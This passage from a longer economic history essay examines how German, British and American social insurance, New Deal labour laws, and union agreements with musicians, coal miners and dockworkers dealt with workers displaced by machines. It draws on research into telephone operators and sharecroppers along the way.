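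### Whether the reform made socialists less radical

Some German historians call the reform a success for a different reason, arguing that social insurance tied workers to the state even as many kept voting socialist. Hans-Ulrich Wehler cites the socialists' support for the war in 1914 as a sign of this. The German Empire also had no socialist revolution during the decades of peace after the reform.

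Kersting tries to reconcile the two views by arguing that the party became more moderate to keep its credibility. If it had rejected the insurance completely, Bismarck could have claimed all the credit. Instead, socialists promoted worker-run mutual health funds, which the law accepted as an alternative to the official ones. The party held over 1,000 events to recruit members. About 800,000 workers, almost a fifth of those insured, belonged to these funds in 1885, even though employers did not contribute to them.

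This is doubtful evidence of workers' loyalties. According to Bauernschuster and colleagues, employers preferred to hire members of voluntary funds because they cost less, so some workers may have joined to get a job. Kersting says the mutual funds' share remained stable afterwards, but Bauernschuster and colleagues report that it fell below 10% by 1893.

Kersting also finds that the socialist vote did not rise more in newly insured areas where people subscribed to the party's illegal radical newspaper. This suggests that radical agitation did not drive the gains, but it doesn't show that the reform made anyone more moderate. The ban itself had left elections as the party's main legal activity, which gave its Reichstag members more influence. And in 1891 the party adopted a more openly Marxist programme, although its practical demands were still reformist.

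So a concession can make an opposition party both larger and less dangerous. The evidence that social insurance made the German party larger is much stronger than the evidence that it made the party less dangerous.

### Who paid for German insurance

Sickness contributions averaged 1.5% of wages. A worker who earned 20 marks a week paid 20 pfennigs, and his employer paid 10. If employers recovered their share by holding down wages, workers paid the full contribution. Kersting cites the economic historian Peter Lindert's doubt that the insurance redistributed income at all. The scheme took little from factory owners, but it did transfer money from healthy workers to sick ones, and workers clearly gained if it helped them live longer.

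Some large employers came to like the scheme. They had already been paying for their own health funds, and compulsory insurance imposed similar costs on their competitors. Howard Marvel suggested a similar motive for large mill owners' support of Britain's 1833 Factory Act.

None of the three laws insured workers against losing their jobs. A healthy person under 70 who lost a job to a machine could claim nothing under them. The "right to work" in Bismarck's speech never became law, and Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927.

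There is also little sign that displacement produced these laws. Bismarck worried about the growing number of industrial workers and how they voted. Workers who had lost their trades to machines were a different, less organised group.

### Unemployment insurance in Britain

British ministers mentioned displacement when they first proposed unemployment insurance. In his Budget speech of April 1909, David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, spoke of the hardship of horse-cab drivers who were losing their work to motor vehicles. Hansard records that he thought no government could prevent such changes. But he thought a government could provide against trade depressions, which came at regular intervals.

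Winston Churchill, President of the Board of Trade, explained the plan to the Commons three weeks later (Hansard). If insurance was voluntary, he argued, the people most likely to lose their jobs would join and the fund would run out of money. If it was compulsory but only workers paid, the steadier workers would refuse to support the rest. So everyone in a trade would have to join, and employers and the state would contribute too. He did not think it practical to start with every trade at once.

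He chose trades where unemployment was high and varied with the season and the business cycle, and where employers dismissed some workers when business was slack. Textile mills and mines usually cut everyone's hours instead. The chosen trades employed two and a quarter million people, about a third of adult industrial workers, but accounted for nearly half of all unemployment.

These trades were also easier to insure than a dying one, though Churchill did not make this point. A shipyard worker who drew benefit in a slump would probably contribute again when orders recovered, but once the cab trade had disappeared, none of its drivers would.

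Parliament passed the scheme as Part II of the *National Insurance Act 1911*. Part I created health insurance, partly on the German model. Part II was the world's first compulsory national unemployment insurance. It covered building, construction works, shipbuilding, mechanical engineering, ironfounding, vehicle-making and some sawmilling, but not cab driving. Ramsay MacDonald, a Labour MP, had warned in the 1909 debate that schemes based on trade unions would not help women, but this scheme also did little for them because few worked in the insured trades.

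Workers and employers each paid 2½d. a week, and the state added a third of their combined total, or 1⅔d. After a week without work, an unemployed man received 7s. a week for up to 15 weeks in any twelve months. He could draw only one week of benefit for every five contributions, so a new entrant to the trade needed 75 contributions for the full 15 weeks. He would have paid 15s. 7½d. in all and could draw £5 5s. in benefit. Men who had worked in the trade before the Act got credit for up to 25 extra contributions.

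Claimants had to register at a labour exchange, a public job centre of the kind the government had opened in 1910. The exchange could test a man's willingness to work by offering him a job, whereas the Poor Law of 1834 had relied on the workhouse test. He could refuse a job left vacant by a strike, or one in his own district that paid less than he usually earned there. But he lost six weeks of benefit if he had left his last job without good reason or lost it through misconduct.

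The Act also allowed for a little retraining. If a man repeatedly failed to find or keep work because he lacked skill, an official could use the fund to pay for technical instruction, but only if this was likely to save the fund money.

The Labour Party wanted more than this. In February 1911 it proposed a "right to work" amendment in the Commons, and the member who moved it called the planned insurance "rather partial", according to Hansard. But the British scheme protected a man in an insured trade against machines better than the German laws did, because it covered him if a new machine took his job. The benefit lasted only 15 weeks, however, and his loss might be permanent.

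### The strain of mass unemployment

The fund could also afford only a limited amount of unemployment. Each insured worker who had a job brought in 6⅔d a week, or 6d after the tenth that the government could take for administration. Each claimant cost 84d. If *u* is the share of insured workers drawing benefit, the fund breaks even when

84*u* = 6(1 − *u*), so *u* = 1/15, or about 7%.

Actual unemployment could be somewhat higher, because people received nothing in their first week or after their benefit ran out. The Treasury could lend the fund up to £3 million in a bad year. If the fund became insolvent while it owed this money, the Treasury could order benefit to be cut to as little as 5s. and workers' and employers' contributions to be raised by up to a penny each. Benefits could therefore fall during a long slump, when more people needed them.

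In 1920 Parliament extended the scheme to most manual workers outside farming and domestic service, over 11 million people. A severe slump began within months. From 1921 to 1938, unemployment among insured workers averaged about 14%, and it passed 20% in 1931 and 1932. Contribution and benefit rates had changed by then, but no rates that politicians were willing to set could have balanced the fund.

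Governments let people draw benefit for longer than their contributions had earned, and the Treasury lent the fund the difference. By 1931 the fund's debt was over £100 million. That year the government cut benefits by 10% and made people who had used up their insurance benefit pass a test of their whole household's income. Many of them were miners, shipbuilders and cotton workers in districts where the old jobs were not coming back.

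## Telephone operators, sharecroppers and the New Deal, 1920–1940

The United States had no public unemployment insurance in 1920, when its largest employer, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), was starting to replace telephone operators with machines. AT&T and its regional companies employed over 1% of Americans who worked outside farming. About half of these employees were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all of the operators were young, white, American-born women. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

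Telephone operators' work was tiring, and up to 40% of them left each year, but it paid better than factory work. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that 13.7% of white American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some time.

AT&T automated mainly because its network was growing. With *N* telephones there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. In big cities a call had to pass through several operators, so the company needed more and more of them. With mechanical switching, the caller turned a dial to send electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange. Inventors had a working system by the early 1890s, but AT&T began recommending mechanical switching to its regional companies only in 1917. AT&T had 32% of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and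 converted the last ones in 1978. An earlier paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2023), attributes the delay to how much of the rest of the business depended on operators.

### Tracing the operators

In a city of under 100,000 people, the telephone company usually converted every line at once, in a "cutover" that took a few minutes. Similar towns could convert years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from AT&T's archives and from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Of the 2,845 smaller cities in their main sample, 261 had converted by 1940, leaving a large group for comparison. Because larger cities tended to convert first, Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population.

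Following individual women was harder. Historians usually link people from one census to the next by name, age and birthplace, which fails when a woman marries and changes her name. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to the pages of their ancestors. Of about 157,000 women who were operators in 1920 or 1930, they traced 27,473 to the next census. They then matched most of these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, and calculated

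effect = (operators − matched women, in converted cities) − (operators − matched women, in other cities).

Women with descendants who like genealogy are not a random sample, so Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women their method tended to miss. They also found that a cutover did not change a woman's chance of being traced.

Ten years later, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. The difference was small, even though the machines eliminated most of the jobs, because only about a quarter of operators would have stayed that long anyway. The effect was largest for those who had been over 25, who were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain.

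Former operators who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than the one they had left. Their occupations typically paid 5–6% less than those of comparable operators in cities without a cutover. The pay estimate probably misses some losses because it uses typical earnings in each occupation rather than each woman's own earnings.

The federal Women's Bureau published a survey of displaced operators in 1933. Of 78 women in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year after losing their jobs, 33 had found work in other industries, such as shops and offices, and 27 had done neither. Many of the women had spent time unemployed, and many earned less afterwards. The companies had asked local businesses to help find them work. The operators were in a poor position to demand more because company unions had replaced their independent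 unions in the early 1920s.

### The women who came after them

The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50–80% as soon as a city converted. Yet the share of all young white American-born women who had a job, about 40%, hardly changed. The estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points. It is not precise enough to settle the matter, because Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs only with slightly under 90% confidence. But they also found growth in particular occupations that nearly made up for the loss:

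| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.5 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.8 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.5 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.1 |

Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs with similar pay. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

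Most of the additional secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence of new tasks, as when a doctor hires a stenographer to write up patients' notes. Cheaper telephone service does not explain the new jobs, because companies usually raised their rates after a cutover. The jobs did not appear everywhere, and in the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Depression, young women's employment fell after a cutover.

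So people entering the labour market mostly found other work, and workers already in the job bore much of the loss. Nearly the opposite happened with hand spinning in England, where the spinners' daughters and granddaughters had no trade to enter.

### Sharecroppers and the payments to landlords

In the cotton South, a sharecropper's family worked a plot with the landlord's mule and tools, usually for half of the crop. Share tenants had their own animals and equipment and kept a larger share of the crop. By the 1920s a tractor could do most of the ploughing and cultivation, but no practical machine could pick cotton until after the Second World War. A landlord who replaced his tenants with a tractor in spring might have nobody to pick the cotton in autumn. Well-informed observers therefore expected the system to last until someone perfected a mechanical picker.

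Landlords began to change over in the 1930s instead. Whatley's *Labor for the Picking* (1983) gives two reasons. The Depression left so many people without work that a landlord could count on hiring pickers at harvest. The government had also started paying farmers to grow less, which made control of land more valuable but did not secure the tenants' share.

The payments came from the Agricultural Adjustment Act (AAA) of May 1933, one of the first measures of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. It was meant to raise farm prices by cutting production. Under the cotton contract for 1934 and 1935, the government paid about 4½ cents for each pound that the idle land would have grown. The sharecropper was due half a cent and the landlord the rest. On land that would have grown 2,000 pounds, the landlord received $80 and the sharecropper $10. If the landlord used wage workers instead, he kept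 all $90. He also needed fewer families, since he was growing much less cotton.

The contract required landlords to keep their normal number of tenants, but only "insofar as possible". Local committees supervised the programme. According to Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program*, tenants had no place on these committees, and many landowners kept the tenants' money and evicted thousands of people. The textbook *The American Promise* quotes a Black sharecropper who explained that she received only $75 a year in subsidies because the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords too.

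In 1934 Black and white tenants in Arkansas formed the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union, which demanded a fair share of the payments and an end to evictions. Early the next year, lawyers at the agency that ran the programme ruled that landlords had to keep the same tenants, not just the same number. The agency's head withdrew the ruling and dismissed several of the lawyers. The government later paid tenants directly, which made it harder for landlords to cheat them but did not help people who had already lost their land.

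The agricultural census counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930, 716,000 in 1935 and 541,000 in 1940. Sharecroppers usually had families, so the fall of 235,000 affected far more people. The fall does not show how many people lost their work, because many former sharecroppers may have stayed on the farms as wage labourers, with even less security, as the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal pointed out in *An American Dilemma* (1944). Wage workers cost the landlord less. According to a history from the Mississippi Secretary of State, he no longer had to provide their food, clothing and housing, or share the crop.

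Myrdal held the AAA directly responsible for the decline in tenancy, though he thought low cotton prices would eventually have forced cuts without it. The timing puzzled him, because landlords had made most of the acreage cuts before 1935 and the number of tenants fell mainly after that. He suggested that planters had waited to see whether the programme would last, especially after the Supreme Court struck it down in 1936. Congress soon passed a replacement programme.

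Later statistical work supports Myrdal's main conclusion. *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (Depew, Fishback and Rhode, 2013) found that the cotton programme played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black managing tenants, even though evicting them broke the landlords' contracts. It is much less certain how many of the 235,000 went because of the AAA and how many because of tractors or the Depression. The causes also worked together, since government payments went to the landlords who were displacing sharecroppers and helped them buy machinery.

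### The debate on technological unemployment

Some economists of the time thought that machines were causing lasting unemployment. John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", using it to mean that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He expected this to be temporary, and predicted that within a century people might need to work only fifteen hours a week. The Technocracy movement, briefly popular in the United States in 1932 and 1933, claimed that machines had made mass unemployment permanent under the existing economic system. In 1938 the physicist Karl Compton replied that industry as a whole created more jobs than it destroyed, but he accepted that the loss could be very serious for a particular trade or town. Roosevelt was less confident, and told Congress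 in January 1940 that the country had to find jobs faster than invention took them away. The telephone evidence mostly supports Compton, except where the Depression was so deep that other employers were not hiring.

### Three laws

Meanwhile, Congress had passed the largest set of protections that American workers had ever received.

| Law | What it provided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act, 1935 | Protection for workers who joined a union or went on strike, and a duty on employers to bargain | Employers, to the extent that unions won better terms |
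| Social Security Act, 1935 | Old-age pensions, unemployment insurance, and grants for state aid to the poor | Workers and employers for pensions; mainly employers for unemployment insurance; taxpayers for the grants |
| Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | A minimum wage, extra pay for overtime, and limits on child labour | Employers |

The National Labor Relations Act, often called the Wagner Act, created a board to hold union elections in workplaces. If most of the workers voted for a union, their employer had to bargain with it in good faith, but the Act did not stop employers from installing machines. The board could also order an employer to rehire workers fired for union activity, with back pay. The Act banned unions that employers controlled, including the type that had replaced the telephone operators' own unions.

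The Social Security Act set up a national pension from age 65. Starting in 1937, workers and employers each paid 1% of wages up to $3,000 a year, and monthly pensions began in 1940. As in the earlier German and British schemes, contributions earned a right to benefits. For unemployment insurance, Congress taxed the payrolls of employers with eight or more workers, but cancelled up to 90% of the tax if they paid into a state scheme. Employers in a state without a scheme would have paid the full tax while their workers got no benefits, so every state had passed a law by 1937. Benefits were usually about half of former pay, for up to about four months.

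The Fair Labor Standards Act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, which was to rise to 40. Employers had to pay time and a half beyond 44 hours a week at first, and beyond 40 from late 1940. The Act also banned most work by children under 16 in industries that traded across state lines. In 1939 Congress exempted operators at public exchanges that served fewer than 500 telephones.

These laws were mainly a response to the Depression and to labour unrest. About a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933, and dockworkers, lorry drivers and textile workers held huge strikes the next year. The Wagner Act's opening section says that employers' refusal to bargain leads to strikes, which obstruct trade. Fear of machines probably had its greatest influence on the rules about hours. In 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week, and some of its supporters blamed machines for unemployment.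 The bill failed in the House, and the 40-hour standard of 1938 was a much weaker version of the same idea.

The laws came too late for many people who had already lost their work. Most states began paying unemployment benefits in 1938 or 1939, so an operator who lost her job in a cutover in 1925 or 1935 could not claim them, while one who lost it in 1939 usually could.

### Why Congress left out farm and domestic workers

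A displaced sharecropper gained almost nothing from the three laws. The Wagner Act and the pension and unemployment insurance parts of the Social Security Act excluded farm labourers and servants in private homes. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempted farm workers and did not cover most servants because they did not work in trade between states. These exclusions affected about 65% of Black workers and 27% of white workers, although most of those left out were white.

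One explanation is Southern politics. The Democratic Party depended on the South, where few Black people could vote, and Southern Democrats chaired important congressional committees. Planters wanted cheap workers who depended on them. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue in a 1999 book that landlords offered loyal workers protection, such as credit and help with the law, and that federal benefits would have made this protection less valuable. On this view, Southern politicians could accept a larger welfare state once machines had reduced the need for field hands.

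Other scholars, including Gareth Davies, Martha Derthick and Larry DeWitt, emphasise administrative difficulty. The committee that drafted Roosevelt's plan had wanted to include farm and domestic workers in the pension scheme, but Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked Congress to leave them out because he doubted that his department could collect small contributions from millions of farms and households. New insurance schemes elsewhere had often begun with industrial workers for similar reasons. Including the other workers was possible, however, since Germany's pension law of 1889 had covered farm workers and servants from the start.

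The administrative explanation fits the record of who proposed the change to the pensions, but it fits the Wagner Act less well, because that law had no contributions to collect. Southern influence is also clear in another part of the Social Security Act. Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia and his allies removed a requirement that state aid to poor old people be enough for a decent and healthy life, which left Southern officials free to pay Black applicants very little. Most likely, officials worried about the paperwork, and hardly anyone with power in Congress had a reason to overrule them.

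Federal work relief employed some displaced tenants, and from 1935 the Resettlement Administration and its successor lent money to poor farmers and settled several thousand families on new land. These programmes reached only a small part of the people affected, and none entitled a sharecropper to anything when his landlord replaced him with a tractor.

### What unions did to incomes

The Wagner Act may have redistributed more than the other two laws, but for decades nobody could measure this well. The government's main labour survey did not ask about union membership until 1973, though opinion pollsters had been asking since the 1930s. Farber, Herbst and colleagues combined about 980,000 responses from more than 500 surveys, mostly Gallup polls, from 1936 to 1986 in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021). Early Gallup interviewers spoke to too many well-off people and too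 few Southerners, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match the census.

Between 11% and 15% of households had a union member in the late 1930s, with no clear growth from 1937 to 1940. The share then roughly doubled during the Second World War. The Wagner Act alone was probably not enough to produce this growth. Wartime demand for workers helped, and the government let unions enrol new employees automatically at firms with defence contracts.

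To estimate the union premium, Farber and colleagues compared households with similar education, age, race and location:

ln(family income) = *β* × (1 if the household has a union member, 0 if not) + other characteristics.

In nearly every survey from 1936 onwards, union families had roughly 10–20% more income than similar non-union families. Part of this premium could reflect better workers getting the union jobs. But the premium is almost the same when individual households are followed over time, in a survey that reinterviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, so that explanation is less likely.

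Less educated families gained more from union membership. Each extra year of schooling reduced the union premium by about 4 percentage points, so the premium was some 16 points larger for someone with eight years of schooling than for someone with twelve. Each extra year also lowered the chance of living in a union household, by two or three percentage points around 1940 and by five by about 1960. White people were more likely than others to live in union households in the 1930s, but by the 1960s they were about ten points less likely, among people in the same state.

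Inequality should fall if unions raise the incomes of poorer families. It is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 1 if one household has all of it. Farber and colleagues estimated what the coefficient would have been without unions by reweighting non-union households to resemble the whole population. They found that unions account for about a quarter of the fall in inequality between 1936 and 1968, assuming that unions had no effect on non-union workers' pay. Other methods that relax this assumption attribute between 14% and 35% of the fall to unions.

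All of these figures could mislead if unions happened to grow in places that were becoming more equal for other reasons. Farber and colleagues therefore looked at states where the Wagner Act or wartime contracts gave unions an unusually large boost. There, a ten-percentage-point rise in union membership reduced the richest tenth's share of income by about 6 points and raised the labour share by about 3. The evidence is strongest for the war. With the Wagner Act alone, they could not rule out that union growth had no effect, because they had fewer than fifty states to compare. During the Korean War, defence money went to much the same states without the pro-union rules, and neither union membership nor inequality changed in step with it, which supports the view that unions mattered and not just military spending.

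The gains went to people who had jobs in unionised firms. Unions organised AT&T and other giant companies in this period, so the remaining operators could benefit, but those who had already lost their jobs to dial telephones could not. Some unions later used this bargaining power to win compensation for automation. Unions stayed weak in the South, where most sharecroppers lived. But wartime growth in union membership was especially large among non-white workers, and some of the families who had left the cotton farms must have found union jobs in Northern factories.

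## Union agreements that compensated musicians, miners and dockworkers

From the 1940s, some American unions used bargaining rights protected by the Wagner Act to demand payments linked to machines. Musicians won a royalty on records, and coal miners won a charge on each ton of coal. In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers agreed to let their employers mechanise in return for a fixed sum.

### The musicians' royalty on records

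Sound films put roughly 20,000 American cinema musicians out of work within a few years after 1927. Radio stations and bars then played records when they might otherwise have hired bands, so musicians who made records were helping to replace other musicians. On 1 August 1942 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, stopped the union's roughly 140,000 members from making records.

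The record companies held out by relying on stockpiled recordings and on singers, whom the union did not represent. Decca settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia settled in November 1944, after Petrillo defied an order from the National War Labor Board and refused a personal request from President Roosevelt. The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents on each record, depending on its price.

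The union spent the money on free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals, and paid the players its normal rates. This created work all over the country, but it did not compensate anyone for a particular loss. The money went to people who were still playing, even if they had never lost a job, so a cinema violinist who had left music in 1930 got nothing. In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After a second recording ban, which lasted most of 1948, an independent trustee took over the concerts.

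Most members never made a record, so they benefited from the fund. The few who recorded regularly, many of them in Los Angeles, objected because their work produced the royalties. In the 1950s Petrillo also directed some of their pay increases into the fund, along with payments for showing old films on television. Los Angeles musicians revolted in 1956, and two years later a breakaway union won the right to represent players at the major film studios. It rejoined the federation in 1961. From 1964 about half of the record royalty went to the musicians who had played on the recordings, which left less for other musicians.

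### The miners' charge on coal

John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, had argued since the 1920s that the industry should have fewer miners and pay them better. In 1946 coal still powered most American trains, steel mills and power stations. When the miners went on strike that spring, the federal government seized the mines and agreed to a charge of 5 cents per ton of coal for a welfare fund. The mine owners later accepted the charge, which rose to 30 cents in 1950 and 40 cents in 1952. In return for good wages and the fund, Lewis let the companies install whatever machines they liked.

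A charge per ton has an advantage over a payroll contribution, which shrinks when machines replace workers. In 1950 the average miner produced 6.8 tons a day, which brought in about $2 at 30 cents a ton. By 1960 he produced 12.8 tons, which brought in about $5 at the higher rate.

But the number of miners in the soft-coal industry fell from about 416,000 to 169,000 over those ten years. Machines were one cause, but demand also fell as railways switched to diesel and households to oil and gas, and output dropped from 516 million tons to 416 million. If output per miner had stayed the same, this drop would have reduced employment to about 334,000, which accounts for about a third of the lost jobs. The rest were lost because each miner produced more.

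The fund gave retired miners $100 a month, paid for medical care, and in 1956 opened ten hospitals in Appalachia. It did much less for men who lost their jobs before retirement age. From 1953 a miner needed twenty years' work within the previous thirty to qualify for a pension, so someone dismissed at 50 after eighteen years might never get one. As the fund's finances worsened, the trustees stopped cash aid to disabled miners and widows. In 1960 they withdrew medical cover from anyone who had been out of work for more than a year, and soon afterwards cut the pension to $75. In 1962 they announced plans to close some of the hospitals, and unemployed miners in eastern Kentucky organised roving pickets in protest.

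Some of these cuts resulted from falling coal sales and from mines that did not pay the charge, but the trustees had also managed the money badly. In 1971 a federal court found that they had kept large sums in a union-owned bank without earning interest.

### The dockworkers' work rules

West Coast dockworkers had unusual control over their work. In *How Much Does Law Matter?*, Kagan (1989) traces this to a 1934 strike, after which a federal board set up hiring halls where dispatchers chosen by the union sent men to jobs in rotation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), then won rules that limited how hard they had to work. Kagan thinks many of these rules began as reasonable protection and became ways of creating unnecessary jobs.

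By the late 1950s the rules were also reducing members' work, because coastal cargo was moving to lorries and railways. The union also feared that the government might intervene and impose worse terms, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). The union's leader, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues came to see the rules as property that employers could buy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) reports that in the 1960 talks the two sides struggled to agree on what was for sale and at what price.

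The dockworkers' union and the Pacific Maritime Association signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* on 18 October 1960. The association represented the shipping companies and the stevedoring firms that loaded their ships.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each crane load | No more than 2,100 pounds for many goods | The old limit where men still built and moved loads by hand; otherwise any safe load |
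| Cargo arriving on a pallet | Men set it down on the pier and moved it to another pallet | It could go straight to the ship |
| Men in the ship's hold | Usually eight, with four resting while four worked | At least four; six to unload by hand and eight to load by hand |
| New machinery | The union could obstruct it | Employers could install it and propose a crew size, subject to arbitration |

The agreement banned "speed-up", which it defined as an onerous workload on an individual. It also required men to keep working during most disputes. If they struck in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund.

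### The payments

The employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. Together with $1.5 million from a 1959 agreement, this made a fund of $29 million. Of that, $11 million was for an earnings guarantee, and the rest was for retirement, disability and death benefits.

A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 at 65, on top of his pension, or retire as early as 62 and receive $220 a month for three years. At the basic rate of $2.82 an hour, $7,920 equaled about seventy 40-hour weeks of pay. The union and the employers could also agree to make older men retire early, and each man then received another $100 a month until he was 65.

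The earnings guarantee applied if average hours in a port fell below 140 over four weeks, or 35 a week. Before deductions for other income, each eligible man was due

benefit = (140 − average hours) × $2.857.

If the average was 120 hours, for example, the benefit was about $57. The guarantee covered only hours lost because of machinery or the new work rules, not those lost because trade was slack. Employers also agreed not to lay off any fully registered man because of mechanisation.

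The agreement's most important condition was that workers had to be fully registered to claim on the fund. Fully registered men, known as Class A, got first choice of the work, followed by Class B men, who were on probation, and then casual workers. The workers with no claim on the fund were therefore the most likely to lose work to a machine. In 1963 the union and employers removed 82 Class B men from the San Francisco register.

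### What the employers saved

The earnings guarantee never paid out, because trade grew and average hours stayed above 35 a week. In 1966 the fund divided the $13 million it had set aside among Class A men registered since 1960. Each received about $1,223, so about 10,600 men must have shared the money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) counts 8,726 dockworkers among them, and clerks who kept cargo records also qualified.

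The $29 million fund was worth about $2,700 for each of these men, if they are the right group to count. Dividing it among all 16,428 dockworkers, clerks and foremen there were in 1958 gives $1,765 each. These averages equal roughly three to four weeks' basic pay for each year of the agreement, but a man who retired received far more than one who stayed.

Employers gained much more. The economist Paul Hartman estimated that productivity rose by about 30% in the first few years, mostly because the union gave up work rules. (Keesling dates his estimate to 1964, Kagan to within two years of the agreement.) Keesling also cites Max Kossoris's estimate that employers made a net gain of $120 million. If the $120 million is what remained after they paid for the fund, the fund was about a fifth of the total gain.

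Keesling's own table allows a rough check. It records the hours worked, the labour cost per hour and the tons handled per hour for each year, and

labour saving = hours worked × (tons per hour ÷ tons per hour in 1960 − 1) × labour cost per hour.

This adds up to about $128 million from 1961 to mid-1966, before subtracting the fund, which is close enough to make Kossoris's estimate plausible. The total leaves out the value of getting ships back to sea sooner, but it also includes some improvement that would have happened without the agreement.

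| | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour (1960 = 100) | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton (1960 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 100 | $4.13 | 100 |
| 1965 | 24.4 | 131 | $5.31 | 98 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 240 | $6.94 | 70 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 561 | $15.53 | 67 |

Until 1965, labour costs per hour rose almost as fast as productivity, so the cost of handling a ton hardly changed. Employers still paid less than they would have at the same higher wages without the agreement. The cost per ton fell substantially only later, with containers.

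### The strike of 1971–72

The two sides renewed the agreement in 1966 with $34.5 million for the next five years. The retirement payment rose to $13,000, so men who had put off retiring under the first agreement gained by waiting. They dropped the earnings guarantee because nobody had needed it.

Shipping companies then began packing general cargo into large steel containers, which cranes could move between ship and lorry without anyone handling the goods inside. According to Waterfront Action, a labour history website, the dock work for one ship fell from 11,088 hours to about 850. Hours worked on the coast fell from 26.7 million in 1966 to 19.7 million in 1970, and the union no longer had the guarantee it had held during the boom.

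Dockworkers also wanted to pack and unpack the containers, but much of that work went to members of another union, the Teamsters, in warehouses away from the docks. They resented the "steady men", skilled machine operators who worked for one company instead of taking their turn at the hiring hall, which had kept employers from choosing favourites since the 1930s.

On 1 July 1971, 15,000 Pacific Coast dockworkers began the first coast-wide strike since 1948. President Nixon obtained a court order that sent them back to work in October (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*, 1974). They walked out again in January 1972 and accepted a settlement in February, after the ports had been shut for a total of 134 days.

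The settlement guaranteed Class A men 36 hours' pay a week and Class B men 18. Class B men had not shared in the compensation before, and the guarantee covered work lost to slack trade as well as to machines. The employers limited their contribution to $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge struck down that charge in May. The government's Pay Board, which was trying to control inflation, had already cut the first wage rise from 72 cents an hour to 42.

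Under the 1973 contract, registered men's guaranteed weekly payments shrank if claims exceeded the money available, so Kagan goes too far in saying that they now had a guaranteed income for life. They still had a much better guarantee than most American workers. The workforce fell to 11,401 by 1975, largely because the union and employers did not replace men who retired, died or left. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that its members had suffered only a temporary setback, according to Air Freight News. He was not a neutral judge of the agreement, because he had helped to negotiate it.

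The basic hourly pay of the men who stayed rose from about 25% above the manufacturing average in 1960 to 77% above it in 1986. Shipping companies and their customers still got most of the saving in labour, though they also had to pay for the cranes, ships and containers. Kagan thinks the men captured most of the gain from higher productivity, because output per hour rose about ninefold between 1960 and 1985 while labour cost per ton fell only from $3.35 to $2.78. But those costs are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices more than tripled in that time, so the real labour cost per ton fell by over three-quarters. It would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if real hourly labour costs had not risen at all.

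### The East Coast and its dispute over automation

East Coast dockworkers had a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which at first refused to shrink its gangs. *Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, a paper on the longshore industry, describes how this dispute led to a 1962 strike that closed every port on the East and Gulf coasts, including many where gang size was not at issue. New York's employers later cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17. In exchange, they guaranteed registered men pay for 1,600 hours a year, a guarantee that rose to 2,080 hours by the end of the decade.

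Unlike the West Coast's first guarantee, this one cost a great deal. Thousands of New York men drew pay for days without work as container traffic moved from the city's old piers to New Jersey. From 1972 to 1982, the number of dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts fell from 34,100 to 14,100. Employers funded the guarantee and pensions through a charge on cargo. Kagan reports that by 1985 this charge had helped make handling a container in New York three times as expensive as in Rotterdam.

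The two unions have since moved further apart on machinery. The ILWU accepted automated terminals in its 2008 contract, and several opened in Los Angeles and Long Beach, while the ILA has tried to keep them out. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 ILA members went on strike from Maine to Texas. They returned after three days with a promise of a 62% pay rise over six years, but without an agreement on automation. The hardest question was semi-automated cranes, which stack containers with little help from an operator. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union.

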